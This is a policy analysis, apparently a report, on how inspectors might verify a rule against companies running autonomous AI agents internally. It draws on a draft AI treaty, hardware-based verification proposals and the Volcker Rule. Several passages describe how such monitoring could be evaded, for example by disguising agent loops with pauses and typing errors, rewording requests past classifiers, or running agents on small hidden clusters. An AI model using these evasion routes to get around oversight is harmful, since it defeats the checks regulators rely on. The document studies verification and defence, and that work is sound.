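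The number of people who know about the agents matters more than the technique. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and the regulator picks some of them at random. The table gives the chance that at least one of those picked knows about the agents.

| Employees who know | 5 signers | 100 interviews | 500 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 6% | 27% |
| 20 | 2% | 33% | 88% |
| 200 | 18% | 98% | More than 99% |

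Even then, the person might lie. The regulator could improve the odds by concentrating on staff with access to many chips, but five signatures are still a poor way to detect a secret that few people know. Voluntary reports are also less likely when fewer people know. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 98% when 200 people know and 6% when three do.

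Before AI could do research, a substantial secret project needed a large staff. Scher notes that AI systems are trivially easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers. He expects that once AI can do most of the research, a secret project will need only computing power. A company that once had to trust 200 engineers to keep the secret might need to trust only the three who start the agents and collect the results.

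Those three would still have to get the work into the company's models without raising suspicion. Colleagues would notice if a small team kept delivering more code than its members could plausibly write, or couldn't explain its own code. They wouldn't know that agents had done the work, but they could truthfully sign a statement that they suspected it.

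## A draft treaty halting AI research: checking chips, code and secret sites

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would halt progress towards AI much smarter than people, possibly for decades. It is meant for governments that suspect a rival of building dangerous AI in secret and would not accept signed statements from the rival's engineers or logs from its companies. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that such AI could cause human extinction. They concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist, but the draft shows how far inspectors might go if they trusted nobody's records.

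### What the treaty would restrict

The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, and a technical body would do the daily work. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the code could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

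To enforce these limits, the treaty requires countries to put every cluster of AI chips above a certain size in a declared facility. The threshold is the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and must give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inside the facilities, inspectors could use cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what each chip was doing, and inspectors could rerun some of that work to check the declarations. If these methods did not give enough assurance, operators would have to switch the chips off.

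The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given capability level by a factor of about three each year. The restrictions cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training that could escape monitoring, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

The treaty does not ban agents. Companies could keep running existing models, and the draft's definition of frontier methods excludes methods that do not change a model's weights, such as prompting. An agent could legally spend the night fixing accounting software, but an engineer who improved a training method by hand could be breaking the treaty. A tool-only rule would ban the agent and allow the engineer's work. But to enforce either rule, inspectors would have to know what a company's models were doing during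 inference, which Scher and colleagues say is much harder to verify than whether someone is training a new model.

Inspectors could connect chips with slow network cables that allow inference but prevent training, because with the algorithms of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data during training. No cable could block agents while allowing code completions, since both are inference.

Scher and colleagues accepted weak control of inference because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to help much in creating superintelligence. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. According to the draft's commentary, AI that could automate much of AI development would require controls on inference too, and these would be more invasive.

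### Four checks at a declared company

Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms, published in 2026, uses the draft treaty as its framework. Eight are for finding covert projects, 12 for monitoring declared organisations, five for checking declared chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. The 12 include attestations and resident auditors. Four others could help inspectors find agents at a company they already know about, but Scher chose them to catch forbidden research, so they would have to be adapted for a tool-only rule.

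The company could run an automatic filter (a classifier) over everything that enters and leaves its models, including their tool calls. Under a tool-only rule, the filter would look for chains of requests in which a command's output becomes the next prompt and no person seems to intervene. Many AI companies already use filters to catch prohibited uses. Scher expects that adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy, but that it would be very hard to prove to outsiders that the filter covers all of the company's inference. Methods for proving this still need a lot of research.

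False alarms would be a nuisance. Suppose a company runs ten million sessions in a quarter, of which 100 are forbidden agents. If the filter catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags one lawful session in 1,000, it will raise about 10,090 alarms, only 90 of them real. Checking them at 20 minutes each would occupy six or seven people all quarter, which a regulator could staff. Disguised agents are a more serious problem. People already trick filters by rewording their requests, and an agent's program could likewise put each result into a new request that reads like an engineer's question.

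Alternatively, the chips could block any model that inspectors had not approved. This would show which models the company had used. Scher also considers a list of banned models, but an approved list is safer because nobody can reliably show that an unfamiliar model is unable to do forbidden research. Outsiders would need proof of which model a chip was running, which is hard to provide because the hardware and software are proprietary. Developers would also need a reliable way to make models that could not do the forbidden research. They can filter the training data, remove a skill after training or train the model to refuse, but none of these methods is robust yet. The closest precedent is copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record. Scher ranks the approved list last of the five checks on declared chips.

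An approved list would be even less useful under a tool-only rule, because the same model can be a tool or an agent. The list would help only if every model on it were too weak to work alone for long. Elsewhere in the catalogue, Scher suggests something similar, that a treaty might limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require a low score on tests of AI research. Such a model would probably be a poor research agent, but it would probably also be bad at completing functions, so engineers would lose the tool the rule was supposed to let them keep.

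AI-assisted code review is Scher's first choice for declared organisations. It suits a tool-only rule because the loop that turns a model into an agent is itself code. An AI system would read all of the company's production and research code, and perhaps its experiment logs and documents. It would report only findings relevant to compliance, so human inspectors would not see trade secrets. Companies already use AI to review code, but mostly to find bugs and security flaws. Inspectors would need proof that the right review had happened every time, and a reviewer that was competent, impossible to trick and not trying to sabotage the inspection.

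The review could miss an agent if an engineer wrote the loop on her laptop, used it for one night and deleted it. To prevent this, the catalogue includes monitoring software on employees' work devices, overseen by inspectors, and secured rooms where staff work without personal devices. Both would be unpleasant to work under. The reviewer would also have trouble distinguishing lawful programs from agents. A coding tool might get a correction from a model, run the tests and show an engineer the result. That program already contains most of a loop, and anyone may be able to change the number of attempts it makes before stopping for a person from one to 400.

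Giving inspectors records on request would need the least new technology. The company would keep an auditable record of meetings, code changes and computing jobs, and hand over whatever the inspectors selected. An inspector could ask for everything behind one change to the training code and see whether anyone had discussed it beforehand. Scher also mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of the company's code, which would make its history hard to rewrite. But signing the ledger would not prove that the company recorded everything, and a model could write convincing notes of a meeting that never took place. Scher considers records easier to introduce than resident auditors but weaker as evidence.

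Inspectors could compare the records with something outsiders can see, such as the company's products. A sudden improvement in its models would be suspicious under the treaty, because capabilities are not supposed to rise. A tool-only rule would let engineers improve models as fast as they can, so rapid progress would be only weak evidence that agents had helped.

### Data centres that record their own work

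All four checks work better if inspectors can be sure that the company has left nothing out of the record. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues that an Oxford University group published in July 2025, proposes producing this record with hardware that both sides have inspected.

Both sides would first examine a data centre's chips and wiring, then monitor the building so that nobody could alter the equipment unnoticed. While the chips ran, the hardware would send the inspectors a cryptographic commitment for each piece of data, a short code that works like the hash of a checkpoint. The company would then send the data itself, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides had helped to build and secure. Computers there would check the data against the commitments and run the inspectors' tests. Both sides would see the results, but the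 tests would stay hidden from the company and the data from the inspectors.

After the company had committed to all its inferences, the inspectors could pick a random sample and rerun some of them to check the answers, rather than testing everything.

Harack and colleagues describe two ways of producing the commitments. The first uses "confidential computing", features in some leading AI chips that protect data during a computation and certify which code the chip is running. This could begin fairly soon, though only on chips with those features. The second adds new recording devices to the data centre's network. These could be much simpler than AI chips, so rival governments could inspect them or build them together. The devices might take as little as several months of focused work to develop, but the cost and difficulty of installing them widely are still unclear. Adding new security features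 to AI chips would take several years, and each side would worry about what else the other had added.

The report reaches its optimistic conclusion despite four pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers can split a training run among many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work. The first two mean that inspectors have to check small data centres as well as large ones. The proposed scheme can accommodate secrecy because it reveals test results instead of the underlying data. For armies that will not disclose where their chips are, Harack and colleagues suggest putting the chips in sealed shipping containers. Inspectors would check each container before it left for an unknown location, then monitor it remotely. They call this idea highly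 speculative.

They judge that governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. Much of that effort would go into security, because no civilian AI data centre is thought able to withstand a determined attack by a capable state.

The scheme would solve the embedded evaluators' problem of sessions missing from the log. When trusted hardware commits to all of a data centre's traffic, a session could be missing only if someone had defeated the hardware.

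But the scheme cannot reliably tell an agent from a tool. Harack and colleagues call the verification of agents "underexplored" and say their method is not enough on its own when a computation uses outside tools such as the internet. They add that the same inference can be lawful in one context and unlawful in another, as when a hacker looks for security flaws with or without permission. The coding model poses the same problem because its loop can run outside the data centre. If a request contained the output of a command, the data centre's record would not show whether an engineer or a program had put it there. Sending 400 requests between six in the evening and two in the morning would give a company away, but it could disguise the automation by adding pauses and typing errors.

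Inspectors could extend the monitored area to every computer that receives the model's output, but at a large developer that would mean thousands of office machines. A less burdensome measure would use what Harack and colleagues call an inference plan, in which a company declares the model, the hardware and the permitted uses in advance. The plan can limit how many tokens each kind of user gets, and the hardware can enforce the limit. A regulator could set it at the amount a person can read, which for a fast reader at 400 tokens a minute is 192,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. An engineer could still run an agent within the limit, so the limit would not verify a ban, but she could not run dozens of agents under her own name.

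### How much fits in a small cluster

These methods show only what happens on chips that inspectors know about. Harack and colleagues say their approaches to governing inference are not designed to prove anything about other computing. To check that computing, governments would have to find the chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate how hard that would be for sites of different sizes. The last column below is based on the same assumption as the earlier estimate of hidden agents, that each agent uses a million tokens an hour and therefore about 7.3 H100s.

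| H100-equivalents at the site | Could governments find it? | Agents it could run |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, such sites are hard to hide | About 13,700 |
| 10,000 | Probably | About 1,370 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | About 137 |
| 100 | Perhaps only with difficulty | About 14 |
| 16 | The treaty does not require monitoring | About 2 |

Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so even a cluster the treaty doesn't cover could run a very large model. Agents don't have to be in the same building. Fifty sites with 16 chips each could run about 110 agents, which could work separately and exchange text over an ordinary connection. The treaty forbids countries from splitting up clusters to avoid monitoring, but to enforce this, inspectors would have to notice that the sites belonged together.

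Agents doing AI research would also need chips for their experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied how many chips such research has taken. He listed 36 improvements to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the computing used to train every model for the original paper and noted the hardware. Where a paper gave too little information, he sometimes got figures from its authors, but some gaps remained.

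About half of the improvements could have been made with eight or fewer H100s. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, came from experiments on a single machine with eight older chips, which together had about 1% of the capacity of eight H100s. Some improvements needed many chips but hardly any computing time. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s because its inventors had to test it on a large system.

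The figures leave out failed experiments, which researchers seldom publish, and much of the later testing of whether a method still helps in a large model. Barnett also had to exclude methods that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret, and chose to leave out later stages of training. For these reasons, the 36 improvements probably took more computing than his figures show. But researchers with only eight chips would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and let the rest run longer. Barnett therefore treats his figures as a minimum for the computing the researchers used, though they may have needed less.

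The amount of hardware used to develop new improvements also roughly doubled each year. If that continues, a typical improvement will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Scher adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group trying to advance the frontier would probably need more chips and be easier to detect.

Better algorithms would let a hidden group do more with fewer chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 as a case study. Training it took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for a Llama model that performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. But if algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the treaty's limit of 16 chips would have to fall to less than one within three years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues think monitoring consumers' computers would be wrong and perhaps impossible,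 so they want to restrict research to avoid the need for it.

A company hiding agents from an inspector who enforces a tool-only rule might need no chips for running experiments. Its agents would break the rule just by fixing bugs, which would require only computing for their own inference and the ordinary servers that run the software.

### When a secret site needs no experts

The treaty depends partly on how few people can do frontier research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and think a few hundred of them may be critical. Governments could keep track of a group that size. A secret laboratory would have to recruit some of them, and people might notice that they had left their usual jobs.

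Once AI systems can do the research, the laboratory needs only chips and the weights of a capable model. A government could use a model whose developer had published the weights, or it could steal them. Scher doubts that any company's security would stop a well-resourced state. An AI company already has the weights of its own models. It could buy 96 H100s for about $3 million at 2025 prices, put them in a rented building and run 13 agents there day and night without hiring anyone.

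The treaty's challenge inspections, which allow a search of a suspected site, would be a weak defence against this. They are limited to 20 a year in each country, and the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus. The United States and China both sit on the council, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, although doing so would look suspicious. After approval, the host country has 24 hours to open the site. Officials can watch it in the meantime and search people and vehicles as they leave. Nobody could empty a large data centre in that time, but the staff of a small one could wipe its disks.

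Scher notes that governments can monitor AI systems more closely than they can monitor people without raising the same legal and moral objections. Automation helps inspectors in this way, but only where governments know the systems exist.

Inspectors may have a better chance of catching the secret laboratory when it tries to use its results. It would want a large cluster to train a large model, and inspectors would be monitoring those. Scher therefore proposes that they review the code of training runs on these clusters for new methods, which would be evidence of forbidden research. This might work well for the treaty, but new methods are legal under a tool-only rule. Finding one would not show that an autonomous agent had developed it, because an engineer could claim it as her own work.

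### The assumption that divides them

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could verify compliance with detailed rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge and is unsure how easy verification would be. According to the draft treaty's commentary, which is more pessimistic about inference, it could become impossible to confirm that chips are doing only permitted work if models advance far enough before a treaty takes effect.

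The optimistic and pessimistic conclusions can both be right, because they are mostly about different chips. Harack and colleagues show how a country could prove what its declared chips were doing. Their result would extend to a whole country only if nearly all the chips capable of forbidden work were at sites the inspectors knew about. They acknowledge that a government able to account credibly for one team's work can hardly prove that no other team exists. They would use intelligence work to look for undeclared sites, and account for as many chips as possible to limit what could be hidden.

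The rule determines how many unknown chips are tolerable. Under the treaty, a cluster of 16 H100s can go unmonitored because it would take about two years of continuous training to reach the banned amount. But running two agents on the same cluster would immediately break a tool-only rule.

Inspectors are more likely to know about all of a company's chips than all of a country's. A country can keep foreign inspectors out of a secret site and perhaps make its own chips. A company has to buy or rent its chips, and almost all the most advanced ones come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. The company's own government can also search its offices and read its accounts. Inspectors could compare the manufacturer's deliveries with the chips they had counted. They would also have to account for broken chips, because a company with a million chips could easily pass off 100 missing ones as scrap.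 The treaty addresses this by counting every broken chip as working until inspectors have certified its destruction.

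## The Volcker Rule: checking that banks do not trade for themselves

No government has yet tried to confirm that a company is running no AI agents, but American regulators have worked on a similar problem in banking for more than a decade. The Volcker Rule, passed in 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act after the financial crisis, lets banks buy and sell securities to serve customers but forbids proprietary trading, or trading for short-term profit on their own account. It also restricts their stakes in hedge funds.

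The Volcker Rule limits the risks that banks take, so it is only an analogy for a tool-only rule. But its drafters had to decide what evidence would distinguish a forbidden activity from a permitted one that looks almost the same, and there is now some record of how well their choices worked.

### One trade, two purposes

A bank's bond desk buys $20 million of a company's bonds from a pension fund. If the trader bought them because insurers usually want such bonds within a week, the trade is lawful market-making, which means standing ready to buy from and sell to customers. If she bought them because she expected the price to rise within days, it is proprietary trading, which the rule bans. The payment and the account holding the bonds are the same either way, and she may have had both reasons.

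*Regulating Motivation*, a law review article, quotes Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, complaining in 2012 that traders would need "a lawyer and a psychiatrist" beside them to determine their intent.

Regulators turned much of the question about motive into one about quantity. The Federal Reserve's text of the rule, *Proprietary Trading and Certain Interests in and Relationships with Covered Funds* (2014), requires a desk to plan its market-making so as not to exceed "the reasonably expected near term demands" of its customers. If customers have been buying $20 million of such bonds a week, a desk that holds $20 million is probably serving them, but the managers of a desk that holds $300 million, or 15 weeks' supply, would need to justify holding that much. The desk must also routinely offer both to buy and to sell, and the bank must not design its traders' pay to reward proprietary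 trading. Money and Banking's *The Costs of Inefficient Regulation* calls such conditions "somewhat subjective", which is a fair criticism, especially for bonds that customers seldom trade.

The original rule also put a burden of proof on the bank. *Proprietary Trading and Certain Interests in and Relationships with Covered Funds* (2015), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's version for national banks, presumed that a position held for fewer than 60 days was a short-term trade. The bank then had to show that it had bought for some other purpose, or that an exemption such as market-making applied.

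A tool-only rule could borrow both ideas. The regulator could presume that any session with more than 20 actions between human inputs was an agent, and require the company to show otherwise, since it knows far more about the session. She could also compare the amount of text that internal models write with the amount that people could have read. A thousand fast readers could get through about 192 million tokens in a working day. If the models wrote two billion that day, people read less than a tenth of it. Some of the rest might be lawful, such as the output of misuse filters, but the company would have to account for it.

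### Measures, examiners and a signature

Banks with large trading operations had to calculate seven measures for each desk on every trading day. The agencies revised the list in 2019.

| Measure in the 2013 rule | What it records | Since the 2019 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-facing trade ratio | Trades with customers compared with other trades | Transaction volumes instead |
| Inventory turnover | Value traded, divided by the desk's holdings at the start of the period | Daily positions instead |
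| Inventory aging | How long the desk has held its assets and liabilities | Dropped |
| Profit and loss attribution | Whether profit came from older positions or the day's new trades | Kept |
| Risk and position limits | How much risk the desk may take, and how much it is taking | Kept |
| Value-at-risk | The loss a desk should exceed on only about one day in 100 | Kept, without the version for periods of market stress |
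| Risk factor sensitivities | How profit would change if, say, interest rates moved | Dropped |

Several of these measures give clues to why a desk is trading. For example, two desks might each start the month with $200 million of bonds. The first trades $3 billion in 30 days, a turnover of 15. It deals mostly with customers and earns its profit from the small gap between its buying and selling prices on new trades. The second trades $300 million, a turnover of 1.5, mostly with other dealers, and nearly all its profit comes from a rise in the price of bonds it already held. A regulator would want to visit the second desk first, because it looks more like a desk trading for the bank itself.

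The second desk might still be honest, since a dealer in obscure bonds can wait months for a buyer. A desk that speculated on an exchange could also resemble the first desk, because the original ratio counted anonymous exchange trades as trades with customers. Both the original and the current text of the rule state that the measures are "not intended to serve as a dispositive tool" for identifying forbidden trading. Regulators use them to choose which desks to examine, and how often.

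AFR, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complained that the agencies had set no numerical thresholds for when a desk's trading counted as proprietary (AFR, 2015). The original rule instead required banks with the largest operations to set thresholds for their own desks and investigate when a desk crossed one. Public thresholds would have been easier to enforce, but traders could have learned to stay just inside them. Similarly, if AI agents were allowed a known number of actions between human instructions, an engineer could stay under the limit by typing "carry on".

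Examiners follow up on unusual measures. The OCC stations teams of examiners at the largest national banks, much as the nuclear regulator posts resident inspectors to power plants. By law, they can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The Volcker Rule also requires banks to keep the records behind the measures for five years and produce them on request. An examiner who notices an odd turnover figure can ask for the trades that produced it, the desk's written limits and the name of whoever approved an exception.

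The third kind of evidence is the chief executive's annual attestation. By 31 March each year, she must state in writing that the bank has processes to maintain, enforce and test a programme "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance. According to guidance from the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, the timing of the first attestation gave chief executives a chance to review the finished programme before signing. The chief executive does not attest that nobody traded for the bank's own account or, as executives do under Sarbanes-Oxley, that the bank's reports are accurate. She attests only to processes she can check, so she could truthfully sign the day after a trader broke the rule.

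### The Deutsche Bank penalty

On 30 March 2016, Deutsche Bank's co-chief executive gave the Federal Reserve an attestation that disclosed weaknesses in the bank's Volcker compliance. A little over a year later, the bank agreed to pay $19.7 million. *Federal Reserve Board Obtains First Volcker Rule Consent Order* (Katz and Forster, 2017) reports that the Federal Reserve had found significant weaknesses in how the bank estimated its customers' near-term demand, and that the bank's control staff had not sufficiently challenged the trading desks' methods. Poor measures and weak controls also limited the bank's ability to detect forbidden trades.

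The Federal Reserve penalised the bank for being poorly equipped to find forbidden trades, and did not announce that it had found any. Under a tool-only rule, a regulator could likewise fine a company for large gaps in its logs without having to prove that agents had been running during them. Such fines would give companies a reason to close the gaps, which reading more transcripts would not do.

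The case also shows that an executive may disclose bad news when the form covers controls rather than guilt. The fine was for failings before the attestation, but it came after an honest disclosure, so other chief executives may have wrongly concluded that the bank was fined for the disclosure. A regulator of AI companies should promise lower fines for weaknesses that companies report themselves.

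On the same day, the Federal Reserve (2017) fined Deutsche Bank another $136.9 million over foreign exchange trading. The bank had failed to notice its traders discussing their positions with competitors in electronic chatrooms. This fine was not under the Volcker Rule, but it shows how a bank can hold detailed records of every trade and still miss what its traders are doing.

### The 2019 simplification

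The agencies revised the rule in November 2019. According to the OCC's *Volcker Rule* (2019), they had proposed the changes to clarify which activities the rule prohibited and to improve supervision. Cleary Gottlieb's *Agencies Adopt Final Rule Implementing Key Elements of Volcker 2.0*, a law firm's memo, describes the revision as part of wider efforts to reduce compliance burdens. Banks now have to report the measures only if they have at least $20 billion in trading assets and liabilities, up from $10 billion, and only these banks need their chief executives to sign the attestation. Regulators presume that banks with less than $1 billion comply unless an examination shows otherwise.

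For the largest banks, regulators can still derive some of the information that was dropped from the list. They can work out the customer ratio from the transaction volumes, which now also list a bank's trades with itself separately. For securities, they can estimate turnover from the volumes and positions. But they no longer receive a schedule of how long each desk has held its assets.

The changes to the burden of proof matter more. The agencies no longer presume that positions held for fewer than 60 days are proprietary trading, and they now presume that those held for 60 days or longer are not. They also presume that a desk is serving its customers' demand if the bank sets limits based on that demand and enforces them. The Federal Reserve reviews the limits and can rebut the presumption, but a trader who speculates within her desk's limits is now unlikely to attract attention.

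The Volcker Rule is written as a ban, but regulators enforce it partly as a cap. This makes sense for banks, because a little hidden speculation does not endanger a large bank. It would be a poor model for a ban on running autonomous AI agents internally if even fifty hidden agents were too many.

### What happened to banks' trading

The best evidence that the rule changed banks' behaviour comes from their profits. In *Banks as Regulated Traders*, Falato, Iercosan and Zikes (2019) used regulatory data to estimate how strongly banks' weekly trading profits moved with the markets for shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. Profits that move with share prices suggest that a desk is betting on shares, because a desk that only serves customers and hedges its holdings should earn about the same whether prices rise or fall. They found that American banks had large exposures to the stock market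 before the rule and cut them afterwards. The result held when they used the staggered introduction of the reporting requirements to isolate the rule's effect.

That is encouraging, but it concerns the overall size of banks' bets. A few traders speculating with small sums would barely affect a large bank's weekly profits, so the study cannot show that proprietary trading stopped. The method also has no obvious equivalent for AI. A bet on shares shows up in a bank's profits when the market moves, whereas a bug fix has the same effect on a company's results whether an agent or an engineer made it.

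Cruder figures are harder to interpret. The AFR Education Fund (2018) pointed out that trading revenue had not fallen as a share of total revenue at the largest trading banks since the rule took effect, and took this as a sign that the rule had done little. But market-making, which the rule permits, also produces trading revenue, so the share could stay the same even if banks replaced forbidden trades with permitted ones. A company's total internal inference would be just as ambiguous under a tool-only rule.

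The rule also seems to have discouraged some lawful trading. Bao, O'Hara and Zhou (2018), in *The Volcker Rule and corporate bond market making in times of stress*, found that newly downgraded corporate bonds, which many investors want to sell, became harder to trade after the rule. Dealers covered by it had cut back their market-making, and other dealers had not made up the difference. Banks also faced new capital rules in those years, and *The Effects of the Volcker Rule on Corporate Bond Trading* discusses how hard it is to separate the effects. Bao and colleagues showed, however, that even covered dealers not constrained by those other rules had changed their behaviour. AI companies might similarly respond to a tool-only rule by restricting lawful coding tools rather than risk a dispute over whether a tool counts as an agent.

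Whitehead (2017) testified to Congress that some of the proprietary trading banned at banks had moved to hedge funds and other less regulated firms. He thought banks remained exposed to the risks, but at least the trading was no longer on their own books. If AI companies similarly moved their agents to contractors and bought back the results, a rule that covered only the tools would achieve very little.

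### Where the analogy breaks down

A bank needs another party to trade with, so its trades leave records with people who do not work for it. An agent session inside an AI company may leave no records outside the company.

| Evidence | A bank's trade | An internal agent session |
|---|---|---|
| Another party | A buyer or seller with its own records | None |
| Price | Comparable with the market price at the time | None |
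| Transfer | Settlement records at other institutions | None |
| The company's own records | The trading desk's books | Logs, if the company kept them |

These outside records can expose a false entry. In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had hidden enormous bets behind invented trades. He was caught when a bank he had named as the other party did not recognise the trades. The other party to a trade is often supervised too. Lawfare notes that FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, has rules governing at least one side of nearly every US securities transaction.

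Outside records do not show why the bank traded. The pension fund in the example knows that it sold $20 million of bonds on Monday, but not what the bank's trader hoped would happen by Friday. The records do give examiners a nearly complete list of trades, so they can spend their time working out which were lawful. An inspector at an AI company would have to establish that the list of sessions was complete before relying on any measure calculated from it. Only an agent rented from another company would leave something like a counterparty's record.

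The AI inspector's job would be easier than a bank examiner's in one respect. A tool-only rule depends on what happened, not on why, and a complete log would usually show whether a person chose each step. She would have to judge what an engineer was thinking only when the engineer had approved every step and the dispute was over whether those approvals were real decisions.

Bank examiners also had their powers long before the Volcker Rule, while the evaluators now inside AI companies work on terms the companies set. A legislature could fix that by giving AI inspectors the same right to demand records and question staff under oath. An internal agent session would still have no counterparty, but the recording devices that Harack and colleagues propose could at least create a record of the work done on known chips that the company could not alter.
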